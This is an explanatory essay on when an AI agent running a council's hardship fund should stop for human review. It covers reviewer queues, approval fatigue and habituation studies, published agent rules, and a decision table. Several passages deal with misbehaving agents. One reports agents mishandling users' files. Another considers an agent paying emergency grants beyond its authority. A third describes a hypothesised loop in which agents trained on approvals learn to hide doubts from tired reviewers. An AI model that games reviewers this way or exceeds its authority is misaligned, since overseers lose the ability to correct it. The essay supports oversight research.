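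Suppose requests arrive at random and the officer can handle four an hour, at an average of 15 minutes each. At three requests an hour, the officer is busy 75% of the time. With c² = 1, the average wait before review is 3 × 15 = 45 minutes, so an agent gets its answer after an average of one hour. At 3.8 requests an hour, the officer is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 19 × 15 = 285 minutes, and an answer takes five hours. The officer finishes 27% more reviews per hour, but answers take five times as long. At four or more requests an hour, the queue grows without limit.

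The last column of the table below shows what happens if reviews still average 15 minutes, but nine in ten take 5 minutes and one takes 105, perhaps because the officer has to consult elected members.

| Requests per hour | Every review takes 15 minutes | Random review times | Mostly short reviews, a few very long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 minutes | 30 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 3 | 38 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours 8 minutes |
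| 3.8 | 2 hours 38 minutes | 5 hours | 12 hours 8 minutes |

Questions about values may well follow the last pattern, because most have an obvious answer and a few need a meeting. A council would probably measure the average review time, which doesn't show this difference.

These figures assume that requests keep arriving at the same rate however long the queue is. This is realistic when many departments send them, but a small team of agents will send fewer requests while some of its members are waiting. With eight agents that each work for two hours on average between requests and stop until they get an answer, the average delay would be only about 37 minutes, but the council would lose nearly a quarter of each agent's day to waiting.

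Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a reviewer with a long queue has a good reason to check less, because time spent on one item delays all the others. It makes sense to let more low- and medium-risk items through unread and spend less time on the rest, so a reviewer may check less carefully without being tired or lazy. In their model, delegating to AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing the work and repairing missed errors takes less human time than doing the work by hand. If a clerk could sort a form in five minutes, an agent whose sorting takes ten minutes to check makes the queue longer.

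### Approval fatigue

People can also review less carefully simply because the requests keep coming. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic consider this approval fatigue a core weakness of human oversight. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when short of time.

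Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but its request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

In its August 2026 announcement about Claude Code, Anthropic reported that reviewers approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of plans. These figures alone don't prove that anyone was careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were unsafe.

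Anthropic also reported an experiment that provides better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

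The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain why more than four fifths of the testers approved the command early on. Fewer requests might have raised the 5% only to 17%, which is still below the roughly 22% at which a pause before the hardship fund's letters became worth the delay.

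Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. In the announcement, it promotes its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and says that customers who use it complete more work. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users.

Even if the figures are accurate, dangerous commands are not value choices. A programmer who reads such a command carefully can see that it will do damage, and an automated check can be trained to block it. No such check can decide whether need should come before benefit. The officer might do much better than the testers if the agent asked directly which ranking rule to use, and worse if it asked only for permission to send the letters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information someone needs to judge an action may lie outside that action.

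### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

Reviewers can also change over months, whereas experiments last a few hours. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects between January and July 2025. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten such submissions. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest tenth.

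Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the evidence best. The submissions did not get smaller over this period, and the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient about everything, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. But the researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during 2025. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would have been right to approve more of it and would have found less to comment on.

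The median time between a submission and its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that submissions spent longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time reading them. That would match Bartolucci and Vivo's prediction about overloaded reviewers, though the records don't measure reading time.

Two of the same researchers and another colleague published a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026). They confirmed the rise in approvals but found no steady decline in four measures of how informative the comments were, such as how often they referred to particular pieces of code or proposed a change. Reviewers were writing fewer comments, but those comments were about as specific as before. This is weaker evidence of inattention than a fall in both number and specificity would have been.

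Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on automation for a long time gradually lose the skills they need to oversee it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. For example, an officer who has not read a hardship application for two years may no longer know which questions to ask about a ranking. Their article is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and other kinds of automation.

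### Whether fewer requests restore attention

Three questions about values in ten hours would hardly tire the officer, but many routine requests alongside them could. If the agent asked before sending each of the 4,000 letters and the officer took ten seconds over each request, the approvals would take more than 11 hours, longer than the task itself. After a morning of clicking "approve", the officer might give a question about incomplete applications no more thought than a request to send another letter.

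In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires according to an assumed curve and found that sending every action for approval let more dangerous ones through than sending only some. But real people do not always become more careful when they get fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote their own permission rules saw fewer requests about actions that went beyond the task than those using other designs, but approved more of those actions. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead.

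Fatigue also changes the calculation about how far apart reviews should be. Suppose the officer has a probability d of noticing an unwanted choice at each review, and each miss lets another full interval of dependent work build up. The agent then has to redo, on average:

T/2 + T × (1 − d)/d

If the officer catches half of the unwanted choices (d = 0.5), the time lost per hour of work is 30 minutes with reviews every two hours and about 26 minutes with hourly reviews, so the officer should review more often. But if hourly reviews are so tiring that d falls to 0.3, the loss rises to about 36 minutes, and the officer would do better to review every two hours. The formula also holds only if the officer is as likely to notice a choice on the second review as on the first. If the officer missed the ranking rule because the agent's summary left it out, reviewing the same summary again will not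 help.

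## Rules for matching the moment of review to the choice

An officer who can review only a few requests carefully has to decide which choices to review and when. AI companies and governments have published rules on when an agent should stop and check with a person. Most focus on risky actions, and several would let the agent go through step 3 without pausing.

### What the published rules cover

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation. They see a stronger case for firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a rule to manipulate the model. Their first priority is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human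 oversight, for example by resisting an instruction to stop. This lets a person halt the agent but doesn't require the agent to ask for a review.

The constitution's guidance on long autonomous tasks fits the officer's problem more closely. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as sending a question while it continues, or making its choices clear and reversible. It should be especially careful before destructive actions, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. Saving a ranking rule destroys nothing, so an agent following this guidance might well continue past step 3, provided the officer could easily find and change the rule.

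OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgment where their instructions give no guidance, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. An agent could easily mistake the ranking rule for a missing detail, since writing it into a file affects nobody yet.

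Other parts of the Spec favour asking. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. It also wanted agents to keep to an agreed scope of autonomy, which can specify which side effects the user accepts and when the agent must pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that users could not override the earlier rule on controlling side effects but can now explicitly switch it off. Under the new version, models should also check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and should not treat a prediction of what someone would decide as that person's actual decision.

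That last rule fits step 3 better than anything else in these documents. An agent that is 90% sure the officer would choose severity of need still doesn't have the officer's decision. Under the rule, an agent also can't justify going ahead by saying it expects approval afterwards.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, includes a companion report with ten principles for managing agents. Principle 10 calls for human decisions at defined points, based on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. The Singapore government's own framework is more specific, with four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and boundaries the user has set. The ranking rule could count as a high-stakes decision, but sending an email or making a payment fits these triggers much more clearly than saving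 a file does.

Principle 10 would also let people relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. This works for errors such as misread payslips, but it works badly for values if the evidence of reliability is a record of late approvals. When refusing is very difficult, an officer can approve the agent's choices every time and still have preferred a different rule each time.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for overreliance, and override or stop them, but it doesn't specify when an agent should pause. The Act classes systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits as high-risk, so a council in an EU country would probably have to comply. Article 14 was due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European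 Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that stop buttons and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions, and that oversight can be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of using an agent.

| Rule | Main reason for human involvement | Effect at step 3 |
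|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | A destructive action is next | Probably no pause, but the choice should be visible and easy to change |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The agent is unsure what the person wants or would endorse, or its action has side effects | A question, if the agent notices the doubt |
| Singapore Consensus, Principle 10 | The action is risky, sensitive or hard to reverse | A pause only if the council has classed the choice as sensitive |
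| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person sees a reason to intervene | No pause unless the officer steps in |

Only the Model Spec deals fairly directly with choices that depend on what people want, and there it means the person giving instructions. Shi and DiFranzo add that an agent has reason to pause when an action affects people other than the person who delegated the task, which the other rules mostly leave implicit. Almost everything the agent does in the hardship fund affects such people.

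### Arrangements between the three moments

Under a veto window, the agent announces what it will do and does it unless the reviewer objects in time. The idea comes from a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, in which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6, it tells the person its plan in plenty of time for them to stop it, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. Later versions of the scale describe level 6 as allowing the person a restricted time to veto the action.

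A veto window causes little delay because the agent doesn't wait indefinitely for an answer. But silence could mean either that the officer read the message and agreed or that they never opened it. The risk that they never opened it grows as the officer gets busier. If three requests arrive an hour and the officer can handle four, with random review times, the officer answers within a two-hour window about 86% of the time. At 3.8 requests an hour, that falls to 33%, and restoring the 86% would take a ten-hour window. The council could instead treat silence as a refusal, as German law does when a seller asks a principal to ratify a contract, but that would make the veto window a checkpoint with a deadline.

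Preparing two versions in parallel lets the officer postpone the choice and compare real lists, but it doesn't save work. Suppose the list for the second ranking rule takes five extra steps, or 75 minutes. If the agent prepares it only when the officer asks, and the officer asks one time in five, the average is 15 minutes. Always preparing it therefore takes an extra hour on average, which costs £10 if agent time is £10 an hour. That is a small price for letting the officer see who gains and who loses. The officer's time costs more, especially when further choices multiply the lists.

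To make a provisional choice, the agent picks one option, keeps working and keeps the choice easy to change. For the ranking rule, it would record the two options, its reason for choosing one, the files that depend on the choice and a date by which the officer must confirm it. It would also keep the facts from each form separate from the scores. This record-keeping takes little work, but the officer will see the choice only after it is in place, and it may become permanent because nobody opens the log. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. One remedy they list is to have reviewers write down their own view first. The officer could choose between need and benefit at the start of the day, before learning what the agent has picked.

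The agent can also release its work to a few people before everyone else. If it sends 20 of the council's letters and waits for replies, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them contains a fault present in 10% of all letters. For a fault in 2% of letters, the chance is only 33%, and raising it to 95% would take 149 letters. Any mistake still harms the first recipients, and everyone else waits longer for their letters.

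Staged release reveals some choices better than others. Unsuccessful applicants who get no reasons will soon phone to ask for them, so the officer will learn a lot about step 27 from a trial batch, but almost nothing about step 3, because nobody can infer the ranking rule from a single letter.

### Three questions about a choice

These arrangements and the three moments of review suit different choices. To decide between them, it helps to ask whether someone could have foreseen the choice before the task began, whether later work depends on it, and whether people can undo its effects.

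Whether a choice can be foreseen determines who has to raise it. The officer can put a foreseeable choice into the plan, but the agent has to notice an unforeseen one. How much later work depends on the choice determines how soon an answer is useful, and whether the choice can be reversed determines whether the agent may treat no reply as approval.

| | Foreseen before the task | Not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
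| **Later work depends on it; effects can be undone** | Settle it in the plan, or write a pause into the plan at the step where the facts become known | The agent asks at once and meanwhile does work that doesn't depend on the answer, or prepares both versions |
| **Later work depends on it; effects cannot be undone** | Settle it in the plan and put a compulsory checkpoint before the first lasting effect | The agent stops all dependent work until someone answers |
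| **No later work depends on it; effects can be undone** | Set a rule or a limit in advance and check a sample afterwards | The agent makes a provisional choice, logs it and leaves it for review at the end |
| **No later work depends on it; effects cannot be undone** | Put a compulsory checkpoint directly before the action | The agent holds back that one action, asks, and carries on with everything else |

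In a real task, the third answer usually changes over time. The officer can undo the ranking rule at step 20 but not after the letters go out, so it helps to ask when the effects will become irreversible.

| Step | Foreseeable? | Does later work depend on it? | Until when can people undo it? | Moment of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, ranking rule | Yes | Yes, nearly all of it | End of step 33 | Name both rules in the plan; pause at the end of step 3 to compare a sample |
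| 14, incomplete forms | Partly: the officer expects some, but not a page lost by the website | Yes, the scores of those 600 applicants and the final list | End of step 33 | Pause at step 14; the agent scores the 3,400 complete forms meanwhile |
| 27, reasons for refusal | Yes | Only the letters | End of step 33 for giving reasons; later for withholding them | Settle before step 1 |
| 34, sending letters | Yes | Yes, the payments at step 38 | Not at all once sent | Compulsory checkpoint at the end of step 33, with the ranking rule stated in the request |

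The officer answers one question in advance and reviews work at three pauses. At 15 minutes each, the pauses take 45 minutes.

Step 27 shows a danger in relying on reversibility alone. The council can send reasons next week to people who got none, but it can't take back reasons it has already given. An agent that always took the more reversible option while waiting would always start by withholding reasons. Some applicants might then miss a deadline for contesting the decision, so the option that is easier to undo isn't necessarily fair. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act would have already settled part of this question, because it gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the decision's main elements.

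The questions also don't account for how much a choice matters. The typeface of the letters is foreseeable and can't be changed after step 34, but no officer should stop an agent to discuss it. The questions also work only if someone answers them correctly. If the agent thinks a status change is private when the council's system automatically texts the applicant, it will look in the wrong row.

### When acting and waiting both do lasting harm

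Suppose the agent works overnight. At four in the morning it reads messages from 40 applicants whose landlords will change the locks at eight unless they receive £2,000. Nobody planned for this. Under the table's rules, the agent should hold back the payments and ask the officer, who starts work at nine. By then, the 40 households may have lost their homes.

Paying them does lasting harm too. The fund has only 1,000 grants, so each emergency payment takes one from somebody else, and the council will not get the £80,000 back from the landlords. Paying people because a grant will save their homes also reopens step 3, because it means ranking by expected benefit, at least for these 40, even if the officer has chosen severity of need.

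The published rules offer little help in choosing when to review. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model should default to inaction when two of the Spec's top-level rules conflict, but few ordinary dilemmas involve such a conflict. Askell and colleagues warn that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. That is a reason not to treat delay as harmless, but it doesn't show that the agent should pay.

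The best argument for letting the agent act is that the loss would be large and certain. But the council never gave the agent authority to jump the queue, and the agent may be wrong about the emergency. If the agent pays anyone who writes "I will be evicted at eight", applicants will learn to write that. Askell and colleagues prefer a firm rule in situations like this, where people could exploit the agent's discretion.

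The council can write such a rule without foreseeing the particular night. It could authorise payments of up to £50,000 when the applicant would lose their home before anyone can answer, the landlord confirms the debt, and the applicant would receive a grant under every ranking the officer is still considering. If 25 of the 40 applicants meet those conditions, the agent pays them and holds the other 15 payments.

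Some of those 15 may lose their homes, and no rule about timing prevents that if everyone with authority is asleep. Having a second reviewer on call would prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that several people take shifts when oversight is long-running and high-stakes, though their main reason is fatigue. For a small council, an overnight rota might cost more than running the agent.

### Small choices that add up to a policy

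An agent reading 4,000 forms might find 300 applicants who owe money to relatives. Each time, it has to decide whether a family loan counts as debt. Each decision changes one score slightly, and the agent can correct it later. According to the table, it should make a provisional choice, log it and move on, and it does this 300 times.

If the agent leaves out family loans every time, people who borrow from relatives will look less needy than people who owe the same amount to a bank. Some applicants avoid banks because their religion forbids paying interest. The council would then have a policy that disadvantages a religious minority, although nobody proposed it and each entry in the log looks trivial.

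The agent should apply the questions to groups of similar judgments rather than to each case separately, and ask the officer when a group reaches a set size. The choice about family loans as a whole affects 300 scores, which puts it in the top row of the table. If the limit is 20 judgments and family loans are spread evenly through the forms, the agent would ask after about 267 applications, or 7% of the total. The officer would make one decision, and the agent would revise at most 20 scores.

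Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar approach called batch review, in which an agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together to help people judge related actions. It suits this case well because the officer, reviewing the first 267 applications as a batch, could notice a pattern in the treatment of family loans that no single form would show.

The weakness of grouping is that the agent decides what belongs together. It may file "owes mother £900" under debt and "aunt has been paying the rent" under income, so neither group reaches the limit. Splitting the forms among ten agents makes this worse, since each would see about 30 family loans and might divide them into groups of fewer than 20. The council can add a check that does not depend on the agent's categories, such as comparing the success rates of applicants from different neighbourhoods or religious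 groups before step 34. A large difference would give the officer a reason to look for the cause while the list is still easy to change, though it wouldn't prove that the policy is unfair.

### Whether reviewers stay able to review

These rules all assume that the reviewer can give a good answer when the agent asks. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents erode this ability, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". Part of their case is that people lose skill through long reliance on automation, but they also argue that agents give people more to oversee. A user has to pursue a goal, approve actions, judge their accuracy and foresee their consequences, using material that arrives faster than anyone can read it.

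The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed plan more readily than one that admits doubts. If developers count those approvals as success, later agents will produce more plans of that kind, and reviewers will have even less reason to think. An agent built to point out the choice between need and benefit might score worse than one that doesn't mention it. This loop is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk and does not measure it.

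The broader argument may combine two causes that need different remedies. Much of the evidence on lost skills concerns people who stop doing a task because a machine does it, such as people who write essays with a chatbot. That evidence supports the claim that delegation weakens reviewers more than the claim that reviewing itself weakens them, since the effects of reviewing have more to do with fatigue and repetition.

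Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections, one of which is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They answer that people evaluate search results themselves, while an agent asks them to authorise a series of actions they have to keep in mind. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code suggest at least some adaptation, since experienced users interrupted more often than new ones, although experienced users also let more actions through automatically.

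Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong or make people too trusting. They add that no screen design can undo the effects of a long session or replace expertise the reviewer lacks.

The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are well aligned with human values. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences relies on the judgment of the same worn-down reviewers. The council's authority over the fund is also a reason for it to review value-laden choices, however well aligned the agent is.

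Several of the paper's remedies would suit the hardship fund. The council can avoid appointing a reviewer whose performance target is to pay out the money by Friday. It can also plant errors to test whether the officer is paying attention. A value choice has no wrong answer to plant, but if the officer has already written down "expected benefit" as the basis for ranking, the council can slip in a sample ranked by severity and see whether the officer objects. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing well. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

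They recommend regular practice without AI to keep up the officer's knowledge of the subject. Ranking 48 applications by hand before each fund, at five minutes each, would take the officer four hours, more than five times as long as the three pauses.
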